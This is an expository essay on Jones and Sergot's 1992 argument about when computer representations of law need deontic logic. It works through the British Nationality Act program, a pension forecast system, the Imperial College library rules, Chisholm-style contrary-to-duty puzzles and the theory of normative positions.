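# Jones and Sergot (1992) on when the representation of law needs deontic logic

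## The paper and the dispute it entered

"Deontic logic in the representation of law: towards a methodology" is a 1992 article by the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot, published in the first volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Anyone who wants a computer to reason with legal rules must write them in a formal language. The article concerns whether that language needs special symbols for obligation and permission or whether ordinary if-then statements are enough. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, supplies such symbols.

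Jones, of the University of Oslo, and Sergot, of Imperial College London, argued that a designer has to take deontic logic seriously, "in some form or other", whenever a representation of the law must separate what ought to be the case (the ideal) from what is the case (the actual) and reason about the difference. The claim does not cover applications that never need this distinction, and it leaves open which deontic logic to use. In their view, researchers had reached no consensus on the matter because many misunderstood what deontic logic is and many paid too much attention to the surface wording of statutes. Their main example is the library regulations at Imperial College, supplemented by smaller examples from law proper. The article ends with the theory of normative positions, which combines deontic logic with a logic of action to list the possible duties and permissions between agents.

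Jones and Sergot first presented the argument in December 1991, in a paper on the role of deontic logic in characterising normative systems, at the first workshop on deontic logic in computer science, in Amsterdam. The journal article followed in 1992. According to Imperial College London's list of Sergot's publications, a 1993 book chapter, "On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems", reprints almost all of the article as its first part and a companion paper on computer security as its second. The last version, Jones and Sergot (1995), *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, gives the specification of computer systems as much weight as law. Its abstract states the thesis more loosely, saying that deontic logic matters "as soon as one is forced to make explicit" the distinction between ideal and actual, with no mention of reasoning about it.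 The 1992 condition is stricter, and the argument should be judged by it.

### Obligation, permission and the ideal

Georg Henrik von Wright founded deontic logic as an academic field in 1951, when he noticed that obligation and permission relate to each other much as necessity and possibility do. The best-known system based on that analogy is standard deontic logic, which adds to ordinary logic the operators O, "it is obligatory that", and P, "it is permitted that". Only one needs to be basic. Just as "possible" means "not necessarily not", "permitted" means "not obligatory not", so PA is short for not-O-not-A. To forbid A is to make not-A obligatory.

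Suppose that Maria's lease requires her to pay her rent on the first of each month, and let A stand for "Maria pays the March rent on 1 March". McNamara and Prakken set out the usual way of interpreting OA ("A is obligatory") and PA ("A is permitted") in *Introduction*, a survey of the field. This interpretation uses ideal alternatives to the actual situation, in which everything goes as the actual situation's norms require. OA is true when A holds in all of these alternatives, and PA is true when A holds in at least one. Maria pays on the first in every ideal alternative, so paying on the first is obligatory. If the lease leaves the method open, she pays in cash in some of them and by bank transfer in others, so paying in cash is permitted but not obligatory.

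In this picture, OA implies PA, because the system requires every situation to have at least one ideal alternative, and whatever holds in all of them holds in at least one. For the same reason, A and not-A can never both be obligatory. Many philosophers dislike this consequence because it seems to rule out genuine moral dilemmas by definition.

OA does not imply A, however. The definition does not require the actual situation to be one of its own ideal alternatives, and Maria may have spent the rent money. OA and not-A are then both true, which is a violation. Necessity is different, since whatever is necessarily true is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls the corresponding principle for obligation "transparently false", because people can violate their obligations. Logicians arrived at standard deontic logic by taking an existing logic of necessity and replacing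 the principle that the necessary is true with the weaker principle that the obligatory is permitted. In an earlier system, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, what ought to be the case turned out to be equivalent to what is the case, so the system could not describe a violation such as unpaid rent.

The remaining principles are that if it ought to be that A implies B, and A ought to be, then B ought to be, and that anything the logic can prove counts as obligatory. Together they imply that every logical consequence of an obligation is itself an obligation. Logicians have contested all of this, and Jones and Sergot did not tie their thesis to any one system. The thesis does depend on the distinction between OA and A. A designer who enters Maria's duty as the plain statement "Maria pays the March rent on 1 March", and later enters the fact that she did not, has written a contradiction. To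 avoid it, the designer needs an operator like O or some other device that makes the same distinction.

### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

Sergot's earlier work on representing law had not used deontic logic. In the 1980s he belonged to the Logic Programming Group at Imperial College. Logic programming means writing knowledge as if-then rules that a computer can run, as in the language Prolog. The group's best-known legal experiment applied it to the British Nationality Act 1981, a controversial statute that had introduced several new classes of citizenship. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how they did it.

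Each rule in such a program has one conclusion and any number of conditions: A if B₁ and B₂ and so on. Section 1(1) of the act covers children born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force. Here is the rule for it, slightly tidied.

A person x acquires British citizenship on date y under section 1(1) if:

- the birth of x took place in the United Kingdom;
- the date of that birth is y;
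- y is 1 January 1983 or later; and
- on date y a parent of x held British citizenship or had settled in the United Kingdom.

Further rules set out who counts as a parent and what it means to be settled, and so on down to terms that the act leaves undefined, where the user has to supply the answer. Prolog runs the rules backwards, from conclusion to conditions. In the article's sample session, the user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The system finds a rule with that conclusion, turns its conditions into new questions, and has the user enter Peter's date of birth (3 May 1983), his place of birth, his father's name and some facts about his father's status. It then confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1) and, on request, displays the rules it used.

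Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues put the complete translation at about 500 rules. About 150 of them, on how people acquire citizenship, were running by that December on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group kept having to change rules it had already written when it reached later sections of the act, and it ended up defending trial and error as the only practicable method. The logical difficulties it reported at length were negation (an abandoned baby counts as a citizen unless someone shows the contrary) and clauses about what would have happened if a person had not died. Obligation is not among them, and the article never mentions deontic logic.

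The reason is the kind of law they chose. Section 1(1) is a qualification norm, a rule that defines or classifies, whereas a regulative norm tells someone what they must, may or must not do. Nobody can break section 1(1). A child whose parents are neither citizens nor settled falls outside its definition, and the if-then rule gives the right result by not applying. The section sets out no ideal state of affairs that the actual one could fall short of. Sergot and colleagues described the statute law they had in mind as "basically definitional in nature".

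One clause of the act lets the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, read a reference to twelve months as a reference to six years. The group acknowledged that this is a permission from the minister's point of view, but they replaced it with two ordinary rules, one for the standard case and one with the extra condition that the minister has decided to use the discretion. These rules are enough to work out who is a citizen, and the group claimed no more for them. But the program takes the minister's decision as a fact and cannot represent that he ought not to have made it. Sadri left most of the provisions on offences and the proceedings that follow them untranslated, because they have no bearing on who is a citizen.

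### Two camps

By the late 1980s researchers disagreed about whether this approach could work for law in general. The fullest account of the disagreement from that time is Bench-Capon (1989), *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, a conference paper on what legal advice programs need.

Richard Susskind, whose book *Expert Systems in Law* appeared in 1987, took one side of the debate. He argued that statements of law are full of words such as "must", "ought", "may" and "shall", and he could not see how a program might reason with them without some deontic logic. In the passage that Bench-Capon quotes, he wrote that the need for one "would seem beyond dispute".

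The Nationality Act is an awkward case for this argument. Section 1(1) provides that the child "shall be a British citizen", where "shall" confers a status and imposes no duty. Normative words are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is regulative, and a designer who used the operator O for every "shall" would be copying the drafter's style into the logic. Jones and Sergot's complaint about surface wording fits Susskind's argument closely, although they do not say in the abstract whom they had in mind.

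L. Thorne McCarty reached the same conclusion through his work on TAXMAN, a program that applied rules of corporate tax law. According to Bench-Capon, the limits of its earliest versions persuaded him that legal expert systems needed both a deontic logic and a detailed conceptual model of their subject. He then built such a logic. In *Permissions and Obligations* (1983), he defined the two notions in terms of descriptions of actions and argued that the resulting system avoids the paradoxes that usually trouble deontic logic. His case is stronger than Susskind's because it rests on experience with a working program and not on the wording of statutes. Even so, when McNamara and Prakken surveyed the subject some years later, they found very few applications of deontic logic to legal knowledge, and those few, including McCarty's, were still largely theoretical. They suggested two possible reasons: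 many legal concepts, such as nationality, are purely definitional or only half deontic, and deontic logic had no long computational tradition, so researchers turned to tools that already had working implementations.

Sergot belonged to the other camp. Bench-Capon reports that the Imperial group considered deontic logic and normative reasoning unnecessary in a legal expert system, and thought that a faithful formalisation of the legislation could also replace McCarty's conceptual model. He cites "Representing Legislation as Logic Programs", which Sergot wrote in 1985, and says the group took the same position in many other papers. Bench-Capon was well placed to know, having written with Sergot on welfare benefit law in 1987 and on vague legal terms in 1988. He thought each camp was right about a different kind of user, either the clerk with routine cases or the judge with hard ones. In *The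 Scientific Contribution of Marek Sergot*, Barker, Jones and colleagues (2012) call the Nationality Act article "hugely influential" and say it set the pattern for representing legislation by rules that follow the text. Some warmth is to be expected, since they were writing in a volume in Sergot's honour, and Jones and two people who co-wrote the Nationality Act article were among the contributors or subjects of that history.

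If Bench-Capon reported the group's view correctly, Sergot changed his mind, because the 1992 thesis is incompatible with a general claim that legal expert systems can do without deontic logic. Barker and colleagues date Sergot's work on deontic logic from his collaboration with Jones in the 1990s, which is consistent with such a change. Jones had been writing on the subject for years, and the title of his 1985 paper with Ingmar Pörn, "Ideality, Sub-ideality and Deontic Logic", already contains some of the later vocabulary.

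The Nationality Act article suggests a smaller change. Sergot and colleagues stressed in 1986 that they were not simulating legal reasoning at large, only applying rules mechanically to individual cases, and they dealt with the minister's permission only for the purpose of determining citizenship. The 1992 thesis does not rule out a program built on those terms. The two papers differ over how far the method extends. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues held that organisations' internal regulations have "exactly the same character as legal provisions", and they proposed to build software for payrolls, holidays and promotions directly from such rules. Six years later, Jones and Sergot used a college library's regulations, which borrowers sometimes break by not returning books, as their main example of where deontic logic is needed.

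## A pension office: legal rules that can be applied without deontic logic

In the late 1980s, clerks at the UK Department of Social Security wrote to people who asked whether they could expect a state pension and how much it would be. The department gave the clerks a program for this, the Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice system. The program is the main example in Bench-Capon's 1989 paper, which contains the strongest argument that legal software can do without deontic logic. Jones and Sergot discussed that paper in 1992 and conceded much of it.

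### The forecast system

A forecast depended on a person's employment history, contribution record, marriages, children and absences abroad. Some people had options, such as a married woman who could in certain circumstances use her husband's contribution record in place of her own. Before the program arrived, the office had problems with the accuracy, speed and cost of its forecasts and with the quality of its letters. Bench-Capon blamed the number of rules and their many interactions, which led clerks to overlook the rules that rarely applied. The clerks had no difficulty finding out the facts or deciding whether a given rule applied to those facts.

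The developers used a commercial package for running if-then rules that offered only propositional logic. This logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but does not represent the structure within each statement. It cannot express a general rule about all married women, and it has no operator for obligation. These limits matter little when each forecast concerns one person, because "the applicant is married" can then be a single statement. Bench-Capon thinks the developers could have written the same program in a conventional programming language. They chose an expert system because it was quicker to build and, they thought, easier to maintain.

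A human handled applicants who had worked abroad for a period. The office could identify these applicants easily, so excluding them from the program caused little difficulty. The program handled the remaining cases, which required no judgement.

By 1989 the program was handling more than 300,000 cases a year and had paid back its development cost in less than a year of use. This was unusual, since Susskind's *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, a survey based on a report of January 1990, said that returns on commercial legal AI had so far been low, except for document-drafting systems in the United States. Bench-Capon put the savings at about 1.7 million a year. The digitised paper shows a dollar sign, but a British department would have kept its accounts in pounds, so the currency is uncertain. In a letter printed in Hansard (1994), the record of the UK Parliament, the head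 of the Benefits Agency wrote that the main forecasting service received 476,339 applications in the year to March 1994, and that together with a smaller service for people abroad it cost about £1.5 million to run. A saving of £1.7 million would have exceeded the running cost of both services five years later. That is possible if the clerical work had been expensive, but the letter does not mention the program, so it cannot confirm the saving.

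The paper's other example is the Latent Damage Advisor, which Susskind built with the lawyer Philip Capper. Susskind had written that the need for deontic logic was beyond dispute, yet the package they used also offered no more than propositional logic. The program guides lawyers through the law on damage that comes to light only some time after the negligence that caused it. Bench-Capon reports that its answers sometimes surprised Capper, who had written the first book on the statute, and that on reflection Capper found them right.

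### The adjudicator's "must"

Bench-Capon explained these successes by distinguishing four kinds of "must": logical (two and two must equal four), physical (an unsupported stone must fall), legal (parents must register a child's birth) and prudential (anyone going out in the rain must put on a coat). He accepted that a legal "must", unlike a logical one, does not imply "is".

He then argued that every necessity holds within some set of laws. Stones fall as long as the laws of nature hold, and parents register births as long as they obey the law of the land. The difference between "must" and "is" matters only when we consider cases where those laws fail or are disobeyed. Otherwise, we can treat what must be the case as being the case.

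He then applied this to the junior adjudicator, an official such as a benefits clerk who decides routine cases. The clerk cannot make new law, and could go against existing law only by making an eccentric decision, which one hopes would be overturned on appeal. The clerk's only normative decision is to do the job as the law lays down. After that, the clerk will want software that reasons as though whatever should legally be the case is the case, and such software needs no operator for "should".

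Senior adjudicators, unlike clerks, may have to decide cases where the law is unclear. Bench-Capon's example is a late claim for benefit, which the office rejects unless the claimant shows "good cause" for the delay. Suppose earlier decisions have established that being ill at home is good cause, unless the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably be expected to post the claim. Suppose also that a twelve-year-old counts as such a person and a three-year-old does not. These decisions do not settle the case of a claimant who lives with a six-year-old, so the adjudicator has to turn to general principles, which may conflict. If they do, he cannot treat all of them as binding without contradicting himself. He must choose between them, and his choice may become a precedent that binds the clerks. On this view, deontic reasoning becomes critical only when an adjudicator has to settle unclear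 law in this way.

The argument works well for the clerk's own duties. If the regulations require him to award a certain rate, the program can calculate the rate and leave him to award it. But the law also imposes duties on the people whose cases he handles, and his obedience is no reason to assume that they obey. The comparison with the stone makes this easy to miss. If a stone stayed in the air, physicists would look for an unnoticed force or revise the law of physics, whereas a parent who fails to register a birth has broken a law that still stands. The pension program avoids the problem because it starts from a record of what people did and only has to work out a rate.

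### Wording and purpose

Jones and Sergot accepted much of this. In *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a retrospective on the journal that published the 1992 article, Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues report that they began from Bench-Capon's claim that words such as "must" and "shall" often need no deontic operator. Jones and Sergot agreed that designers can model many fragments of law without one for practical purposes, but cited Henning Herrestad's work on situations that resist such treatment. They held that the wording of a rule is "never a faithful guide for content".

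Pension law sometimes uses "shall" without imposing a duty on the person described. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, quote a section of the Social Security Act 1986 under which a person who was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and who meets certain other conditions, "shall be entitled" to a particular class of pension. Another section defines pensionable age as 65 for a man and 60 for a woman. Both sections are qualification norms, like section 1(1) of the Nationality Act. A woman who was 58 on 5 July 1948 does not qualify for this pension, but she has not broken any rule.

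Regulative norms often contain no "must". Governatori and colleagues note that most prohibitions in the Italian Criminal Code take the form "whoever does … is punished with …", and that modern Australian legislation typically declares it an offence to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. The Italian form is especially easy to misread because it looks like an if-then rule, "x is punished if x steals". A program with that rule would conclude that every thief has been punished, including those the police never caught, and it would contain no statement that stealing is forbidden. A better guide than the wording is whether anyone can violate the provision, which is the first of two questions that Jones and Sergot put to a designer.

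A provision can also belong to either type, depending on who uses it. A clerk preparing a forecast reads "shall be entitled" as stating the conditions for a pension. An auditor checking whether the department paid its pensioners will read the same words as imposing a duty that the department may have failed to perform. Jones and Sergot allowed for this, writing that the designer of each application has to decide "what needs to be represented and what not", and that a purely definitional version is adequate for some applications.

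Jones and Sergot disagree here with Bench-Capon, who argued that legislation contains no task-specific knowledge, so a faithful formalisation of it would serve equally well for every task that uses it. But if a designer has turned each "must" into a plain statement of fact because clerks need nothing more, the auditor cannot use the result. It omits the department's duty to pay, which cannot be inferred from the rest. Bench-Capon could reply that such a version was never faithful. A faithful version would then have to include the duty in some form, even if the clerks never use it.

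A designer can decide case by case what each "shall" means and still follow the structure of the statute. Routen and Bench-Capon imagine a developer who, in August 1978, asks an expert which people can get the pension just described. "Men over 95 and women over 90" would have been a correct answer that month, but a program built on it would have been wrong within a year, because entitlement depends on date of birth, not current age. A program that keeps the two sections as separate rules stays correct, and if Parliament changes the pensionable age, only one rule has to change.

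### Two ways of drawing the line

Both sides therefore accept that some legal software needs deontic logic and some does not. Bench-Capon distinguishes the two by the adjudicator's role, separating routine work from cases where the law is unclear or conflicting. Jones and Sergot distinguish them by whether violation matters to the task. Under both criteria, the pension forecast does not need deontic logic, so its success is no reason to prefer either one.

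Bench-Capon's view and Jones and Sergot's differ on the late claim. Deciding about the six-year-old is work for a senior adjudicator, so Bench-Capon would expect it to need deontic reasoning. By Jones and Sergot's test, the time limit needs no deontic operator, because it is only a condition for receiving the benefit. A claimant who misses it may lose money but has violated nothing. The adjudicator must weigh principles against each other, which is normative reasoning in a broad sense, but standard deontic logic would not help him much, since it cannot describe two binding principles that require opposite decisions.

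The duty to register a birth, one of Bench-Capon's examples of a legal "must", separates them in the other direction. Suppose parents have six weeks to register a child, and a clerk at the register office receives lists of births from the local hospitals. Every Monday she looks for overdue registrations, writes to the parents to say they still have to register, and reports the number to her manager. The law is clear and she has no discretion, so by Bench-Capon's test her software needs no deontic reasoning.

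If the program reasons as he recommends, treating what should be the case as being the case, its rule will be that every child's birth is registered within six weeks. Leo was born on 1 March. On 20 April the program concludes that his parents registered him by 12 April, but the register has no entry for him. If the clerk enters that fact, the program contains a contradiction. If she does not, Leo's parents never get a letter. Her job is not an unusual one to automate, since Susskind listed checklists for auditing compliance with regulations, such as a company's compliance with corporation tax, as one of five classes of legal expert system.

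A defender of Bench-Capon could rewrite the rule so that a registration is overdue if the child is more than six weeks old and the register has no entry. This ordinary if-then rule contains no contradiction, and it is enough if the office wants only a list of names. Jones and Sergot could agree, because their condition for needing deontic logic is that the program must reason about the difference between ideal and actual, not just that somebody might break the rule.

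The letter needs more than the list does because it tells Leo's parents what they still have to do, so the program must record both the duty and the fact that nobody has performed it yet. The designer could introduce another term, such as "owes a registration", and write rules for it. One rule would remove the term once the parents register. Another would let the office accept a late registration, because parents who owe one are permitted to make it. In writing the second rule, the designer would be restating the principle that OA implies PA for a single duty.

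## The Imperial College library: rules that can be broken

The register office had one duty to keep track of. Jones and Sergot's main example has several, one of which arises only when somebody has broken another. It consists of the lending rules of the library at Imperial College. As van Kralingen, Visser and colleagues (1999) reproduce them in *A principled approach to developing legal knowledge systems*, the rules have four articles:

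- Article 1: the borrower must complete a separate form for each volume.
- Article 2: "Books should be returned by the date due."
- Article 3: borrowers must never have more books out than their allowance permits.
- Article 4: "No book will be issued for borrowers who have books overdue".

Undergraduates may borrow up to six books, postgraduates ten and academic staff twenty. Van Kralingen and colleagues added a fifth article for their own knowledge system, under which articles 3 and 4 do not apply to anyone with written permission from the Dean.

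### One overdue book

Anna, an undergraduate, has borrowed a book that is due back on 10 May. On 12 May it is still in her room.

Suppose a designer writes article 2 in the style of the Nationality Act program, as an if-then rule with a fact as its conclusion: a borrower returns a book by a certain date if the borrower took it out and it is due on that date. The program then derives that Anna returned the book by 10 May. The loan record shows that she did not, and entering this produces the same contradiction as Leo's missing registration did. If it is left out, the program finds no borrowers with overdue books, so article 4 applies to no one and Anna can go on borrowing.

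Let r stand for "Anna returns the book by 10 May". With the operator O, article 2 gives Or and the loan record gives not-r. The two are consistent, and together they represent a violation, which other rules can use as a condition. Under article 4, the library ought not to lend Anna another book because she has broken article 2. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises from the violation of another obligation. If all borrowers returned their books on time, article 4 would never apply.

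This is Jones and Sergot's argument about the ideal and the actual in its simplest form, because Article 4 depends on both. Anna cannot borrow if the first book ought to be back and is not. Having a book at home is not enough to bar her, since she also has one due on 20 May and nobody objects to that. Governatori and colleagues point out that rules on penalties and compensation typically work this way.

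### A specification and a guide for users

Jones and Sergot considered two uses of the regulations. They can specify a system by describing how the library, with its staff, borrowers and records, ought to work. They can also serve as norms addressed to users, who consult them to decide what to do. The 1995 version of their paper, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, uses the library to illustrate both the representation of law and the specification of computer systems.

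McNamara and Prakken report that computer scientists have used deontic logic to specify what a fault-tolerant system must do after an error. Others have used it for database constraints that the data ought to satisfy but may not, such as a rule that borrowers return library books within three weeks. If the database rejected every entry that broke this rule, the librarian could not record that a book was late.

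A user needs advice that fits her situation. If Anna asks a program on 12 May what she should do about a book that was due on 10 May, she needs to know that the library will not lend her anything until she returns it. Telling her to return it by 10 May would not help.

The designer might avoid all this by making the rules impossible to break, which Noriega, Chopra and colleagues call regimentation in *Regulated MAS*, a chapter on systems of interacting software agents. They contrast it with regulation, which leaves people able to break a rule but tries to get them to follow it, and they credit Jones and Sergot with introducing the distinction to their field. In their example, a bank's computer can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, because the balance exists only in the computer, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

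Suppose a computer at the desk handles every loan. It can enforce article 1 by refusing to issue a volume until the borrower has completed a form. It can also refuse any loan to a borrower with an overdue book, as article 4 requires. It cannot fetch the book from Anna's room, so she can still break article 2. If the library lent her an electronic copy that stopped opening after 10 May, she could not break that article either. The computer can only partly enforce article 3. It can refuse Anna a seventh book, but if the college cuts the undergraduate allowance to four while she has five books at home, she exceeds it without borrowing anything.

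A program needs no deontic operator for a rule that nobody can break. But making a rule impossible to break, which is called regimentation, takes away flexibility, and McNamara and Prakken note that it may be better to detect breaches than to prevent them where users resist such rigid control. The fifth article shows that regimentation can also prevent what the rules allow. A computer that refused every undergraduate a seventh book would turn away a student who had the Dean's permission to borrow it.

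### Two questions for each article

Jones and Sergot gave designers two questions to ask about any provision. The first is whether there is "any meaningful sense" in which someone can violate it. If so, the second is whether the violation leads to a new state of affairs that "needs to be represented explicitly for the purposes at hand". The table applies both questions to the library as it runs with no computer enforcing the rules.

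| Provision | How someone could violate it | A purpose for which the result matters |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | Anna takes two volumes on one form | Tracing missing volumes through the forms |
| Article 2 | Anna keeps a book after the date due | Deciding whether article 4 applies |
| Article 3 | Anna has seven books at home | Telling her how many to bring back |
| Article 4 | The librarian lends Anna a book on 12 May | Checking the librarian's work |
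| Allowances | Nobody can | None |

The list of allowances fails the first question because it is a qualification norm that only sets how many books count as too many. All four articles pass, although their wording varies. The "will" in article 4 could be a prediction, but van Kralingen and colleagues treat a librarian who lends a book against the rules as having breached a norm.

The answer to the second question depends on what the program is for. A program that only counts the books on the shelves need not represent any of these violations. One that keeps the loan records has to handle a breach of article 4, because the book Anna should not have received on 12 May still has a due date, and article 2 applies to it. If the designer had written article 4 as a statement that such loans do not occur, the program could not record this one without contradiction.

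Article 2 is the only article whose violation triggers another. But a designer who only wants the desk computer to refuse loans can still define "overdue" by comparing dates, as with the clerk's list of late registrations. Jones and Sergot allow this shortcut under their second question, but it is not enough if the program has to work out what Anna should do now.

### A fine and a contradiction

A designer who needs an operator for obligation must also decide what can be inferred from it. Jones and Sergot discussed a rudimentary version that lets a program assert "ought A" and "not-A" together and derive "permitted A" from "ought A". It has no other rules for obligation or permission. Anna's case has required nothing more so far, and the register office achieved something close to this with "owes a registration". Jones and Sergot thought the program's purpose should determine whether this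 version is enough, but warned that a designer who stops there may miss some hard problems.

One of these problems appears if the library introduces a fine for late books, which the four articles do not mention. Let f stand for "Anna pays a fine", and read the arrow as "if … then". The new policy and Anna's case come to four statements:

1. Or: Anna ought to return the book on time.
2. O(r → not-f): it ought to be that if she returns it on time, she pays no fine.
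3. not-r → Of: if she does not return it on time, she ought to pay a fine.
4. not-r: she does not return it on time.

There is nothing odd about this policy, and many libraries have one like it. In standard deontic logic, however, the statements lead to a contradiction:

5. Or → O(not-f), from 2, by the principle that if it ought to be that A implies B, and A ought to be, then B ought to be.
6. O(not-f), from 1 and 5.
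7. Of, from 3 and 4.
8. Pf, from 7, because whatever is obligatory is permitted.
9. not-O(not-f), from 8, by the definition of P.

Line 9 contradicts line 6. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Logicians call such a group of statements a Chisholm set.

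The contradiction arises because standard deontic logic uses a single set of ideal alternatives to interpret O. Anna returns the book on time in all of them, so by line 2 she pays no fine in any of them, but by lines 3 and 4 she pays a fine in all of them. The library's rule about the fine is meant to cover the best that Anna can do once the book is late, and the logic has no separate set of alternatives for that case.

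Rewriting lines 2 and 3 to have the same form does not help. The O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half in line 3. If line 2 becomes r → O(not-f), it follows from line 4 alone, because an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true in this logic. If line 3 becomes O(not-r → f), it follows from line 1, since not-r is false in every ideal alternative. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if Anna is late, she burns down the library. McNamara and Prakken state more generally that the four statements seem consistent and independent of one another, but every plausible translation into standard deontic logic loses one of these properties.

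Lines 6 and 7 both follow by detachment, which derives an unconditional obligation from a conditional obligation and a further premise. The further premise is another obligation for line 6 (deontic detachment) and a fact for line 7 (factual detachment). Standard deontic logic allows both kinds of detachment. Jones and Sergot wrote that anyone who uses deontic logic must decide which principles of detachment to accept and whether to restrict them.

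Logicians have given several answers. One is to replace O with an operator that includes the condition, so that line 3 becomes "f ought to be, given not-r". On the best-known interpretation, this is true when Anna pays in the best situations in which the book is late. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes factual detachment, so the program can no longer infer from Anna's lateness that she ought to pay. The library needs that conclusion before it can send her a bill.

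Another answer is to restrict both principles by time. Deontic detachment holds until it is settled that Anna has broken her first obligation, and factual detachment holds after that. This works well for the library, since Anna ought not to pay a fine up to the end of 10 May and ought to pay one from 11 May. It does not work for Chisholm's man, who has decided not to go but could still change his mind, so nothing is settled. Jones worked on the problem before and after the 1992 article. In 1985, he and Pörn distinguished what should ideally be the case from what should be the case in the actual circumstances, which makes lines 6 and 7 different kinds of obligation. In 1997, he and José Carmo extended the idea of what is settled to include what a person has decided.

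A designer could also drop line 2, reasoning that nobody needs a rule against fining punctual borrowers. The remaining statements are consistent, but they imply that Anna ought both to return the book on time and to pay the fine for returning it late. Henry Prakken and Sergot called this kind of result a "pragmatic oddity" in 1996 and argued that a formalisation should avoid it.

Governatori and colleagues think Jones and Sergot were right not to endorse a particular logic. With so little agreement among logicians, a recommendation would have tied the thesis to one disputed system. Without one, however, a designer who accepts the thesis still has to decide which inferences the program may draw about Anna's fine.

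### Who has to see to it

Article 3 raises a different problem. Let x stand for "Anna has more books than her allowance". The obvious formula is O(not-x), but it doesn't assign a duty to anyone. Van Kralingen and colleagues found two norms in the article. One forbids the borrower to exceed the allowance, and the other forbids the librarian to issue a book to a borrower who has reached it. If Anna leaves the desk with a seventh book, she, the librarian, or both may have broken the rule.

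The 1992 article ends with the theory of normative positions, which can separate these readings because it adds a logic of action. E(Anna, x) means "Anna sees to it that x", whether or not she does so on purpose, and x here is "Anna has more books than her allowance". The norm for the borrower is O(not-E(Anna, x)), and the norm for the librarian is O(not-E(librarian, x)). A third reading, O(E(Anna, not-x)), requires Anna to make sure that she is within her allowance. The readings differ when the college cuts the allowance to four while she has five books. Neither she nor the librarian brought about the excess, so on the first two readings nobody has done wrong, but on the third she has to return a book.

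Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, makes a similar point about article 2. Let R stand for "the book is back by the date due". O(E(Anna, R)) gives Anna the duty, but leaves open whether a friend of hers must, may or must not return the book. The formula may not even capture Anna's own duty. Under a literal reading, she breaks that duty if the friend finds the book and returns it on time without her having any part in it.

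The theory lists all such possibilities systematically. Anna can see to it that x, see to it that not-x, or do neither. A normative position specifies which of the three she may do. There are eight combinations, but standard deontic logic excludes the one in which she may do none of them, leaving seven. Anna and the librarian together have nine pairs of options. Two are impossible, because one person would be making x true while the other made it false. The other seven pairs yield 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions, the number Lars Lindahl reached in 1977 when he refined an earlier list of 26 by Stig Kanger. Sergot shows that the number rises to 255 if we split the pair in which neither person acts by whether x is true anyway, as it is after the cut in the allowance.

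Such lists are too long to work through by hand. In *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions*, Jones and Sergot (1992) applied the theory to who may access which data, and reported that they were developing software at three levels to make the analysis practical. Sergot described a working program in 2001. The user answers questions, and the program discards the positions that the answers rule out. One of his examples is a car park with two administrators and three cars, for which the theory allows 2⁵¹² − 1 positions. A user who starts from a few obvious facts, such as that one administrator's car is banned, can reach a single position in about two dozen questions.

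Sergot wants this much detail about a library or a car park because somebody may have to build a system that advises staff and users on their duties and rights, the second of the two uses in the 1992 article. He also says that the theory does not represent the person to whom a duty is owed, or the power to change other people's duties. The Dean uses such a power when she gives Anna written permission to borrow a seventh book. The theory can describe what Anna and the librarian may do before and after the Dean signs, but it cannot express that the Dean's signature changes what they may do and a fellow student's would not.

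## Later attempts to manage without deontic logic

Few designers of legal software have used a deontic logic since 1992. Some have attached a label such as "ought" to an act and given the program almost no rules for reasoning with that label. Others have written obligations in first-order logic or temporal logic, for which working software already existed.

### Obligation as a label

Jones and Sergot's rudimentary version of deontic logic, in which "ought A" is consistent with "not-A" and implies "permitted A", contained more logic than most programs of its time. In *Is modal logic necessary or to be desired for expert systems*, Herrestad (1996) recalled looking for legal expert systems that used deontic logic and finding none. ESPLEX had deontic operators, but it treated them so simply that he thought the result hardly deserved to be called a logic.

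In 1999, Van Kralingen and colleagues wrote each norm of the Imperial College library as a frame, a form with eight slots for such things as the conditions under which the norm applies, the person it addresses and the act it concerns. One slot holds a label for the norm's "legal modality", which is "ought", "ought not", "may" or, for legal powers, "can". The frame for article 2 applies to a borrower who has taken out a book, and combines the label "ought to" with the act of returning that book by the date due.

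Their model, written in the style of Prolog, takes a description of what happened and lists which norms were breached and by whom. It divides the description into time intervals. For each interval, it applies the relevant definitions to the facts to work out which legally significant acts people performed, then compares those acts with the norms. Given Anna's loan record, it would list her as having breached article 2. No contradiction arises, because the frame records that she ought to return the book without specifying whether she does.

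A breach can also be a condition in another frame. If the library fined late borrowers, a designer could add a frame that applies to anyone who has breached article 2 and gives them the duty to pay. Anna's fine led to a contradiction in standard deontic logic because that logic derives some obligations from others. The frames have no rule for deriving one obligation from another.

Without such rules, however, the program cannot check whether a set of obligations is consistent. Suppose one norm requires Anna to return a book on 20 May and another forbids it because the returns desk is closed that day. The program will find a breach whatever she does, but it will not detect the conflict beforehand unless the designer writes a separate rule for conflicts. Van Kralingen's group avoided this difficulty by assessing cases after they had finished. They acknowledged that working out who should do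 what to satisfy every norm would need a more elaborate model.

The group applied the method to a substantial part of the Dutch Unemployment Benefits Act as well as to a short set of library regulations, and built a Prolog prototype, FRAMER. Its frames record what people ought to do separately from what they did, the distinction Jones and Sergot cared about. Jones and Sergot had asked for deontic logic only "in some form or other", and a label with a test for breach is about the weakest form that could qualify.

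### Acts as objects in first-order logic

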